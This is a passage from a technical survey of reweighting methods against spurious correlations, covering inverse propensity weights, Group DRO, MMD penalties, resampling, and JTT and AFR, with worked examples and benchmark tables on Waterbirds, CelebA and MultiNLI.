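Balancing made accuracy stable but left it low. When the text influences the label, selecting examples by label and attribute creates a new link between the attribute and the useful part of the text. Schrouff and colleagues recommend leaving such data unbalanced and penalising the model for depending on the attribute.

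### When the input mixes label and attribute

A small example shows why *x\** must be recoverable. Let the label *y* and the attribute *a* each be +1 or −1, and let the input be their sum, *x = y + a*. An input of 2 means the label is +1, and an input of −2 means it is −1. An input of 0 means only that the label and attribute differ, so the label could be either +1 or −1.

In the balanced distribution, half the examples have *x* = 0, and their labels are evenly split. The best classifier gets the other half right and can only guess on these, so its error is 25%. If *s* is the share of examples in which label and attribute agree, the error of this classifier is

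$$\text{error}(s) = \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

The classifier's error is zero when the label and the spurious attribute always agree and 50% when they never do. Suppose they agree in 95% of the training data. Weights of about 0.53 for agreeing examples and 10 for disagreeing examples reproduce the balanced distribution, and the weighted loss correctly estimates the classifier's 25% error on that distribution. Reweighting can do no more than this, and the error still depends on the correlation.

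Every assumption behind the unbiased estimate holds in this example, but training on the balanced distribution still does not produce a model without the shortcut. A predictor with the same risk for every *s* exists, but it ignores the input and is wrong half the time. The balanced classifier is never worse than that, so removing the remaining dependence would not be worthwhile here.

When the inputs are noisy, the best predictor on balanced data can still depend on the attribute. Puli and colleagues study inputs with two parts, one close to *y − a* and the other close to *y + a*. Adding the parts cancels the attribute and leaves the label plus noise. But the best predictor on balanced data gives more weight to the less noisy part, so it keeps some of the attribute. Puli and colleagues show that when the correlation between the label and the attribute changes, such a predictor can do worse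 than one that ignores the input.

The remedy is to weight the data and also restrict what the model may use. Given the model's internal summary of the input, the attribute should add no information about the label. The sum *x = y + a* violates this restriction because at *x* = 0 the attribute reveals the label completely. In an experiment with a two-part input, ERM scored 84% on data like the training data and 39% after the correlation reversed. The restricted model scored 71% and 58%, respectively. The best linear combination that satisfies the restriction would have reached 62% after the reversal.

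Schrouff and colleagues found a similar failure with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the attribute determined whether a strip of noise across the top was red or blue. In a mixed version, the strip was red only if the label and the attribute were both 0.

| Training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst-group accuracy without the correlation |
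|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced, colour mixed | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked almost perfectly in the simple case but scored zero in the mixed one, as one would expect from a model that has learned that a red strip always means label 0. Schrouff and colleagues tested the model on images without the mixing, so the appearance of some groups had also changed, and no choice of group weights can correct for that.

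Real photographs fall somewhere in between. On CelebA, Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on a balanced subset of 4,096 portraits and tested it on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4%, up from 31.4% after training on correlated data, but still 16.5 points below the average accuracy of 83.9%. Pretraining on ImageNet narrowed this gap slightly. After further tests, they suspect that other attributes correlated with hair colour partly explain it.

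### Adding a penalty to the weights

Even where Proposition 1 applies, it describes the best predictor on the whole distribution, and a training set is only a sample. Makar and colleagues expect weighting alone to remove the shortcut with unlimited data, but warn that it produces high variance with limited data, so they add a penalty.

The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest gap between the average values that any function from a chosen class takes on the two. For a rich enough class, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Makar and colleagues apply it to the network's internal representation of images, comparing images that have one attribute value with images that have the other. Training minimises

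$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i + \alpha\, \widehat{\text{MMD}}_w^2,$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the subscript *w* means that the MMD uses the weights too.

A representation of the bird alone incurs no penalty, because the bird's appearance is independent of the background in the unconfounded distribution, which makes the MMD zero. Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD is at most τ and the representation determines the label, the risk under any distribution in the family exceeds the unconfounded risk by less than 2τ.

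In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of images with land backgrounds show landbirds and 85% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds. A representation that captures the bird perfectly must therefore differ between the two sets of images, so without the weights, the penalty would push the network to discard information about the bird.

Makar and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds from gulls and warblers, with a 90% correlation in training, and ran 20 simulations. Combining the weights with the MMD penalty did best, especially when the test correlation was very different from the training correlation. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting did best. The penalty also helped when the training data had no correlation, so its benefit does not come only from correcting the shortcut.

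In their other experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the possible shortcut was the patient's sex. They removed women without pneumonia from the training data until 90% of the women had the disease and 90% of the men did not. Each score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

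| Training | Test data with the training correlation | Test data without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The gain from adding the penalty to the weights, from 0.69 to 0.75, is much larger than the standard errors of 0.019 and 0.006. The gain from the weights alone is less certain because the plain model's standard errors over five runs were above 0.06. The plain model also scored surprisingly badly on data like its own training data, where the plain loss is the natural one to minimise.

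### Correlations that persist in deployment

All of these targets assume that the correlation will disappear, but it may only weaken. Suppose that in deployment 80% of each bird type will stand on the matching background, instead of the 95% in training. The correct weights are then about 0.84 for matching images and 4.0 for the others, and the example classifier's error is 6.5%. Practitioners who have a forecast like this should use it instead of a balanced target, though without one they may prefer to minimise the worst-performing group's loss.

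Sometimes the correlation reflects a real difference that will persist, but the designers want to remove it anyway. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of an employment bureau whose records favor white men for senior posts. A model trained on these records would continue the pattern, so Kamiran and Calders weight the records to remove the link between the outcome and a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, without changing any labels.

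Their formula is *p(y)p(a)/p(y,a)*, the same as Makar and colleagues'. In one of their examples, four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants are accepted. The weights are 0.75 for accepted men, 2 for the rejected man, 1.5 for accepted women and 0.67 for rejected women. After weighting, 60% of each sex is accepted.

But Makar and colleagues use the weights to find a model that stays accurate when the correlation changes, whereas Kamiran and Calders want predictions that do not depend on the attribute, for ethical or legal reasons, and accept that this can reduce accuracy. They cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers may not charge women less than men, even though male drivers have more accidents. Their target is therefore a distribution that the law or the designers prefer, and it need not resemble the deployment data.

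Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examined the effect of applying these weights when groups really do differ in risk. They simulated datasets of 10,000 people in two groups, each defined by a shared attribute regardless of label. The first group made up 20% or 50% of the dataset, and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of its members had a medical event, compared with 10% of the second group. The recorded outcomes were accurate. They repeated each setting 3,000 times and used held-out people to compare models with and without the weights.

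Weighting did the most harm when the small group had the higher prevalence. A logistic regression missed 30.7% of this group's cases without weights and 36.8% with them. This rise of 6.1 percentage points means 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. With five other kinds of classifier, the rise was 3.9 to 6.2 points.

The gap between the two groups' miss rates, a common measure of fairness, shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. But 74% of this reduction came from the model missing more cases in the small group, and the rest from it missing fewer in the large one. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have noticed nothing wrong.

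Most of the harm falls on the small group because the weights give both groups the overall prevalence of 10.7%, which is close to the large group's. In the weighted data, the large group's prevalence rises from 10% to 10.7%, while the small group's falls from 13.5% to 10.7%. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, Ionescu and colleagues show that this lowers the small group's log-odds by 0.26. The model then flags members of that group only if their true risk is above about 57%, instead of 50%.

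When the majority group had the higher prevalence, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points. The small group now had the lower prevalence, and its miss rate fell by 11.2 points. The same weights can therefore help a small group a great deal or harm it, depending on which group has the higher prevalence.

These results do not contradict Makar and colleagues, whose graph rules out an effect of the attribute on the label. In the simulations, group membership itself changes the risk and the models receive it as an input, so using it is part of the correct prediction rather than a shortcut.

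How strong the objection is depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues point out that doctors in the United States screen women from racial and ethnic minorities for postpartum depression less often, so records may miss many of their cases and understate the group's prevalence. The weights raise the group's predicted risk, which may partly correct this error.

The correction depends on the assumption that both groups have equal prevalence. Suppose a group that makes up 20% of patients has a true prevalence of 13.5%, but doctors record only 7%, while the other group's recorded 10% is accurate. The weights would bring both groups to 9.4%, which is better for the small group than 7% but still well below 13.5%. If the small group's true prevalence were 7%, the weights would be the same and would overstate its risk. The four group counts are identical in both cases, so telling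 them apart requires outside evidence, such as a study that screened everyone.

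## Which reweighting methods minimise a weighted loss

All the weights so far follow one recipe: choose a target distribution, count the groups and divide the target share by the training share. Many other methods also go by the name of reweighting. Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, interpret several popular remedies for spurious correlations as variants of importance sampling, which weights examples by the same ratio. Calling a method a special case of inverse propensity weighting can mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

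- The method minimises a weighted loss.
- Its weights stay the same throughout training.
- Those fixed weights are inverse propensities for a target that somebody has stated.

The word "stated" matters because any fixed group weights are correct for some target. If group *g* has weight *w(g)*, its share of the weighted data is proportional to *w(g)p(g)*. Suppose a practitioner finds by trial and error that counting each waterbird on land ten times works well. These birds then make up 10.6% of the weighted data, and the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of risk for a deployment with that share, even though the practitioner never claimed that deployment would look like this.

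### Generalised reweighting

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define a class of methods that covers the weakest of the three claims. At step *t* of training, a generalised reweighting method gives example *i* a weight $v_i^{(t)}$ and tries to reduce

$$\hat{R}^{(t)}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{(t)}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{(t)} = 1.$$

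In the static form, the weights do not depend on *t*. ERM and equal-groups weighting are both static. ERM gives every Waterbirds image a weight of 1/4,795. With *G* groups, equal-groups weighting gives an image from a group of size *n_g* a weight of 1/(*G n_g*), which is 1/224 for a waterbird on land and 1/13,992 for a landbird on land. These are the weights from the worked estimate divided by *n*. JTT and AFR, which use a first model's predictions to guess which examples are rare, also train their final model with fixed weights.

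In the dynamic form, the weights change during training, usually in response to the losses. The definition allows any rule for choosing them. Even so, Zhai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if a very wide network is trained by any method in the class until it fits every example, it ends up close to the ERM model.

A stated target doesn't guarantee good results either. Idrissi and colleagues tested a method that balances only the labels, which is inverse propensity weighting for a target where every label is equally common. On Waterbirds, the background remains a strong shortcut under this weighting, and the method's worst-group accuracy was 86.1%, barely above the 85.5% of tuned ERM.

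### Weighting, sampling and discarding

A practitioner can also draw training examples more often from the rare groups instead of multiplying losses. If every group is sampled equally often, the expected gradient (the direction and size of the parameter change that each training step follows) is the same as with the equal-groups weights. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the random variation around that expectation differs between the two methods.

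For a step based on one random example, the expected squared size of the gradient is

$$\sum_g q(g)\, \mathbb{E}_g\|\nabla \ell\|^2 \;\text{(sampling)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_g \frac{q(g)^2}{p(g)}\, \mathbb{E}_g\|\nabla \ell\|^2 \;\text{(weighting)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over group *g*. Weighting multiplies each group's term by *q(g)/p(g)*, the group's own weight. If gradients were equally large in all four Waterbirds groups, the total would be about 7.3 times as large with weighting as with sampling. Since the mean gradient is the same, all of the difference is noise.

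An and colleagues use a toy problem to show how this noise can make training fail. The loss has one parameter θ and two valleys. Group A alone shapes the shallower valley at θ = −1, and group B alone shapes the deeper one at θ = 1. Group B makes up 60% of the target distribution but only 10% of the training data, so its weight is 6.

Suppose θ is already near 1 and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.5. With weighting, nine draws in ten come from group A and don't move θ. The tenth comes from group B and moves θ by 0.5 × 6 = 3 times its distance from the minimum, which leaves it twice as far away on the other side. With sampling, six draws in ten come from group B, and each halves the distance.

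An and colleagues' stability conditions simplify to a learning rate of at most 2 for sampling and at most 2 divided by the weight (one third here) for weighting. In their simulation at a rate of 0.5, a weighted run that started at 1.1 soon moved to the wrong valley, while a sampled run that started at 2 settled near 1. Lower rates don't always prevent this. With a similar loss whose valleys had straight sides, the weighted run still left the deeper valley at a rate of 0.12.

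Groups in real data rarely determine separate valleys in the loss like this, and large batches average out much of the noise. But An and colleagues also found a difference on a bank's marketing records, where 11% of clients had signed up for a deposit. Over ten runs, the model's average probability of ranking a random subscriber above a random non-subscriber was 0.952 with sampling, 0.931 with weighting and 0.928 with neither.

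Subsampling also minimises a weighted loss. It randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, which gives the discarded examples a weight of zero and the rest equal weights. Averaged over the random choice of which examples to keep, each example's weight is proportional to 1/*n_g*, so the target is again a population with equal-sized groups.

On Waterbirds, subsampling keeps only 224 of the 4,795 images but loses little precision when estimating the risk of a fixed model. For the example classifier, the standard deviation of the estimate is 2.3 percentage points after subsampling and 1.8 with all the images and counted shares. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 56 waterbirds on land, which both methods use in full. Subsampling may do more harm when training a network, because the network could learn useful features from the 4,571 discarded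 images.

Sampling with replacement, in which the same image can be drawn repeatedly, can resemble subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues point out that a short training run draws the rare images many times but misses many of the common ones. In 4,795 balanced draws from Waterbirds, each waterbird on land is drawn about 21 times, while only 29% of the landbirds on land are drawn at all.

### How Group DRO chooses its weights

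Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. This method needs no target, because it tries to minimise the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{\lambda} \sum_g \lambda_g R_g(\theta),$$

where the group weights λ are non-negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can never exceed its largest member. The right-hand side shows that Group DRO prepares for every possible mix of the groups at once.

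*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, first describes a simplified version that finds the group with the highest loss, trains on that group alone and repeats. The actual algorithm changes the weights more gradually. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group *g* at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight λ_g by exp(η_λ ℓ), where η_λ controls how fast the weights change.
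4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
5. Update the model with a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the new λ_g.

A high loss therefore raises a group's weight, and a higher weight gives that group more influence on training. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) identifies the weight update as Hedge, a standard rule for shifting weight between options according to their past performance. The paper's version of the algorithm multiplies the loss in step 3 by the number of groups, *G*. Since each group has a 1-in-*G* chance of selection, this is an inverse propensity correction for the random draw during training, not for the make-up of the dataset.

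In practice, Sagawa and colleagues train on batches, and the same rule can use the average loss of each group. Suppose the weights start equal, η_λ is 0.1, and the example classifier's error rates stand in for its losses. If the model did not change, the weights would develop like this:

| Group | Loss | Weight at the start | After 1 update | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.01 | 25% | 24.6% | 1.7% |
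| Landbirds on water | 0.20 | 25% | 25.1% | 11.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.40 | 25% | 25.6% | 84.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.05 | 25% | 24.7% | 2.5% |

In real training, the loss on waterbirds on land would fall as their weight rose, and another group might then become the worst. Group DRO therefore minimises a weighted loss at every step, but the weights change during training. The weight update does not use group sizes, so a large group with a high loss gains weight just as a small one does.

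This makes Group DRO sensitive to losses that are high for reasons training cannot fix. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, give the example of a group whose pictures come from bad cameras. Group DRO would concentrate on that group, reducing its loss slightly while making the other groups' losses much worse. They suggest subtracting a constant from each group's loss before comparing groups, such as the lowest loss that a model trained on that group alone can reach.

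In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem in speech recognition, where each language was a group. The standard loss tends to be higher for long recordings, and the Spanish recordings were long, so Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages that the model recognised best. They therefore divide the loss in the exponent by λ_g + α, where α is a small constant, so that a group that already has a large weight gains less. For the losses in the table and an α close to zero, the weight of waterbirds on land would settle at 61% instead of rising towards 100%. Together with batches of matched length, this division reduced the worst language's error rate by up to 47.1%.

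### Can fixed weights replace Group DRO?

Group DRO's weights change during training, but Proposition 1 of Sagawa and colleagues shows that some fixed set of weights leads to the same model if the loss is convex and the set of allowed models is convex, closed and bounded. A loss is convex if, between any two parameter settings, it never rises above the straight line joining their losses. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks do not.

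Write *h*(θ, λ) for the weighted loss. Under these conditions, a classical result says that the order of minimising and maximising does not matter:

$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda h(\theta, \lambda) = \max_\lambda \min_\theta h(\theta, \lambda).$$

Let θ\* be the solution of the left-hand problem, which is the robust model, and let λ\* be the solution of the right-hand one. Then

$$\min_\theta h(\theta, \lambda^*) \;\le\; h(\theta^*, \lambda^*) \;\le\; \max_\lambda h(\theta^*, \lambda).$$

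The first and last expressions are equal by the previous equation, so the middle one equals both. The first equality means that θ\* minimises the loss with the fixed weights λ\*.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ is trained on two groups, whose risks are *R_A* = θ² and *R_B* = 4(θ − 1)². The worst risk is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both risks are about 0.44. Setting the slope of the weighted risk to zero there gives weights of 2/3 for group A and 1/3 for group B. Equal weights give θ = 0.8, with risks of 0.64 for group A and 0.16 for group B.

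The calculation used the slopes of the two risks at θ = 2/3, so it required knowing the robust solution in advance. It did not use the group sizes. Even if group A made up 99% of the training data, it would still need 2/3 of the total weight to produce the robust model, so the weight can't be inferred from the group's share of the data. Sagawa and colleagues also conclude that finding the weights means solving an equivalent robust problem, and that weighting is therefore no easier than Group DRO.

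Proposition 1 also guarantees only that the robust model is one minimiser of the weighted loss, and there may be others. Suppose two groups have risks θ and 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The robust model has θ = 0.5, and the matching weights are equal. But with equal weights the loss is 0.5 for every θ, so training could end at θ = 0, where the second group has a risk of 1.

Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. In Counterexample 1, Sagawa and colleagues construct a loss for two data points where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1. Three candidate models are enough to show why this can happen:

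| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in point 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist in point 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the weights add up to one, the compromise has a weighted loss of 0.6, while the specialist in the point with the larger weight has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. No choice of weights therefore makes the compromise minimise the weighted loss. With a convex loss, a model halfway between the specialists would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, and training with equal weights could find it.

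It is less clear whether this matters for real networks. Słowik and Bottou prove that, even without convexity, any local solution of the robust problem is a stationary point of some fixed weighted loss, meaning that the loss has zero gradient there. But a stationary point can be a local maximum, and training moves away from those. However, they show that the usual kind of algorithm for Group DRO, which alternates between updating the weights and updating the model, also fails to find such solutions. They conclude that using it differs little in practice from minimising a well-chosen weighted loss.

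I find it most useful to think of Group DRO as a search for weights. Counterexample 1 shows that fixed weights cannot always do the same job, but it does not show that Group DRO finds the solutions they miss. On this view, the practical advantage of Group DRO is that nobody has to guess the weights beforehand.

### How the methods compare

Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM and equal group sampling in 2019, and Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with more methods and more tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

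| Year | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% | – |
| 2019 | Equal group sampling | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% | – |
| 2019 | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | – |
| 2021 | ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| 2021 | Equal group sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| 2021 | Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
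| 2021 | Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

In the later comparison, Group DRO was clearly better than simple balancing only on MultiNLI. The other differences between the three methods that use group labels were within the variation between runs. A pass through the data took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where the correlation affects few examples. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence. The equal-groups target raises this to 50%, and subsampling reaches it by discarding 96% of the data. Group DRO can arrive at a milder reweighting, but fixed weights could too, because the independence target would remove the correlation while keeping negation at 7%. Neither comparison included that target, so Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI may partly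 reflect a poor choice of target for the other methods.

More recent comparisons are less favourable to Group DRO. Shen and Zhao tested the same approaches with known attributes, including on two versions of ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour almost always matches the digit. The percentages in the column headings are the shares of training images that break this pattern.

| Method | ColorMNIST, 0.5% | ColorMNIST, 2% | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
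|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.1% | 56.8% | 67.8% | 48.2% |
| Weighting | 57.8% | 91.5% | 81.2% | 58.3% |
| Sampling | 66.4% | 92.0% | 80.7% | 62.2% |
| Group DRO | 9.0% | 40.9% | 83.6% | 56.5% |

Sampling beat weighting on three of the four datasets, as An and colleagues would predict, though only the gap on the harder ColorMNIST is large compared with the variation between runs. Group DRO did best on Waterbirds and very badly on ColorMNIST. Shen and Zhao chose each model by its average validation accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues found that this way of choosing lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points for Group DRO, 17.2 for equal group sampling and 10.4 for subsampling, so the figures here probably understate what all these methods can achieve.

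Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, did select models by worst-group accuracy. They compared 18 methods on three collections of text, each drawn from two sources. In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had a positive label, and the test data reversed these proportions. Worst-group accuracy averaged 65% with subsampling, 64% with oversampling of the rare groups, and 57% with both group DRO and ERM. The two labels were equally common, as were the two sources, so making the groups equal in size was the same target as making label and source independent, and the problem with MultiNLI could not arise.

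*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually improved accuracy more than the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. But it usually improved accuracy less than RR-ClArC and CFKD, which do not rely on weights. RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to the shortcut, and CFKD trains it on altered copies of images.

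### Adjusted scores and penalties on representations

Some methods that researchers group with reweighting do not minimise a weighted loss. During training, logit adjustment, for example, adds the logarithm of each label's frequency to that label's logit, the score that a classifier converts into a probability. To counter a spurious correlation, it can use the label's frequency among examples with the same attribute.

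Take a picture of a waterbird on land, and let *s* be the amount by which the score for "waterbird" exceeds the score for "landbird". Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on this background, so the loss changes from

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-s}\right) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \log\left(1 + 62\, e^{-s}\right).$$

The adjusted loss is 6 times the plain loss at *s* = 0 and 62 times at *s* = 10, so no fixed weight on the plain loss can reproduce it.

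During training, the adjustment supplies the odds of each bird class given the background, so the model only has to learn the evidence from the bird. In deployment, the practitioner removes the adjustment, and the classifier starts from even odds on either background. Do and colleagues aim for the same even odds by weighting the loss, which the adjustment does not do.

The distinction is less sharp for individual training steps. With two labels, the adjusted loss pushes the scores in the same direction as the plain loss but by a different amount, so each step matches a step on a weighted loss whose weight depends on the model's current scores. With three or more labels, the direction changes as well. Margin methods, which require the correct label to outscore the others by a larger amount when it is rare, work similarly.

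Penalties on representations are less like weighting. The MMD penalty of Makar and colleagues compares whole sets of images, so it is not a sum of per-image losses that could each be weighted. Their full method combines this penalty with a weighted classification loss.

Evidence on such penalties is mixed. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) introduces one and reports the best worst-group accuracy among methods that use group labels throughout, on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. But in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, five methods designed to match representations across sources averaged only 56% to 58%, about the same as ERM. Shen and Zhao found that an MMD penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from ERM's 67.8% to 53.6%. An unweighted penalty could explain this drop, because it would push the network to discard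 information about the bird.

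## Propensities guessed from a model's own mistakes

All the weights so far require knowing the attribute of every training example. But a hospital may have no record of which scanner produced each X-ray, and may not suspect that the scanner matters. It then can't count the groups, so it has to guess each group's share of the training data.

Researchers usually guess which group an example belongs to from a first model's mistakes. An ERM model that relies on the background mostly misclassifies birds whose background doesn't match, so an error suggests that the image belongs to a small group. Examples grouped this way are called a pseudo-group. The standard method is to train once with ERM, give more weight to the examples that the model got wrong or was unsure about, and train again.

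### The weight rules of JTT and AFR

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, introduced the method known as JTT. Its first model makes only a limited number of passes through the data, because a fully trained network would classify nearly every training example correctly and leave no errors to use. If *E* is the set of training examples that this model misclassifies, the second model minimises

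$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Liu and colleagues chose the factor λ that gave the final model the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with attribute labels. The chosen value was 100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA, and 6 on both MultiNLI and CivilComments. If λ is read as an inverse propensity, a value of 100 means that a misclassified image was 100 times less likely to enter the training set than a correctly classified one.

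AFR replaces the two levels of weight with a sliding scale. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the first model to convergence on 80% of the training data and then retrain its last layer on the other 20%. The model has not seen these examples, so it still makes mistakes on them. Let *c_i* be the probability that the first model gives to the correct label of example *i*, and let *n_y* be the number of held-back examples with label *y*. The weights are

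$$\mu_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma c_i}, \qquad \text{which implies a propensity proportional to} \qquad n_{y_i}\, e^{\gamma c_i}.$$

The first factor balances the labels, and the second raises the weight of poorly predicted examples. The constant γ is tuned on worst-group validation accuracy, like JTT's λ. At γ = 4.4, an example whose correct label has probability 0 under the first model gets 81 times the weight of an example with the same label at probability 1.

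Qiu and colleagues collected these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| AFR | No | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Both methods recover much of what Group DRO gains from attribute labels, but they still need some labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average validation accuracy instead, it reached only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM figures in the table. But a few labels can be enough. JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, and AFR achieved nearly its full gain there with five.

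### Zhou and Zhu's derivation

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) derives weights from a propensity and describes JTT and AFR as special implementations of that derivation. The JTT and AFR papers do not derive their weights this way.

Like the missing-data derivation of the Horvitz-Thompson weights, theirs treats the real dataset as the observed part of an ideal one with *N* examples. In the ideal dataset, all *K* attribute values are equally common within each label. The probability of being observed, π(*y*, *a*), depends on an example's label and attribute. To correct for this, they average the loss within each group and then give all groups with the same label equal influence:

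$$L = \sum_y \frac{n_y}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_a \frac{1}{n_{y,a}} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y,\, a_i = a} \ell_i.$$

Here *n_y* is the number of observed examples with label *y*, and *n_{y,a}* is the number in group *(y, a)*. This loss is sound because it is the equal-attributes weighting with shares computed from these counts.

The attributes are unknown, so Zhou and Zhu put an estimate *p̂(a|y)* in place of the true share *p(a|y)*. With *s_j* marking the observed examples as before, the loss and its expectation become

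$$L_{IPW} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{s_j\, \ell_j}{K\, \hat p(a_j \mid y_j)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L_{IPW}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(y_j, a_j)}{K\, \hat p(a_j \mid y_j)}\, \ell_j.$$

They conclude that the loss is unbiased when *p̂(a|y)* = π(*y*, *a*)/*K*.

This condition can almost never hold. For each label, the shares *p̂(a|y)* sum to one over the attribute values, while the quantities π(*y*, *a*)/*K* sum to the average observation probability. That average is one only if every example was observed, in which case the groups are already balanced and need no correction.

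The derivation confuses two probabilities: the chance of observing an example from a group, and the group's share of the observed examples with its label. Write π̄_y for the average observation probability of label *y*. The true share and the expectation that follows from it are

$$p(a \mid y) = \frac{\pi(y,a)}{K\, \bar\pi_y}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[L_{IPW}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar\pi_{y_j}\, \ell_j.$$

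If the shares are estimated perfectly, the loss is correct except for one factor per label, which is the fraction of that label's ideal examples that were observed.

If the fraction is the same for every label, it is a constant that leaves the best model unchanged, and dividing by the number of observed examples instead of *N* removes it. In Waterbirds, for example, if the ideal dataset has 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds on each background, the real dataset contains 52.6% of both the ideal landbirds and the ideal waterbirds, so the fraction is harmless. But if the ideal dataset has 3,498 images in all four groups, the real one contains 52.6% of the landbirds and only 15.9% of the waterbirds. Errors on waterbirds are then underweighted by a factor of 3.3 relative to errors on landbirds. The fraction therefore matters when the label shares in deployment will differ from those in training.

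In their experiments, Zhou and Zhu use a different weight from the one they derive. They split each label's examples into two pseudo-groups, those the first model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, and estimate the propensity as each pseudo-group's share of the whole dataset instead of its share of the label. All pseudo-groups then carry equal total weight, and so do the labels. On CivilComments, this raises toxic comments from 11% of the total weight to 50%, while the derived loss would keep them at 11%.

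### Are JTT and AFR special cases?

JTT's and AFR's weights always fit Zhou and Zhu's formula, because any positive weight is the inverse of some number. Both methods pass the first two levels of the three-level test because they minimise a weighted loss with fixed weights. They fail the third because neither states a target and then estimates the propensities for it.

If JTT's factor were an inverse frequency, it would equal the number of correctly classified examples divided by the number of errors, which would give the two pseudo-groups equal weight. This is easy to check because the sizes of the error sets follow from the recall and precision that Liu and colleagues report for the worst group.

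| Dataset | Share of training set in *E* | Inverse-frequency factor | Tuned factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.4% | 18 | 100 |
| CelebA | 8.6% | 11 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | 29.5% | 2.4 | 6 |
| CivilComments | 11.3% | 8 | 6 |

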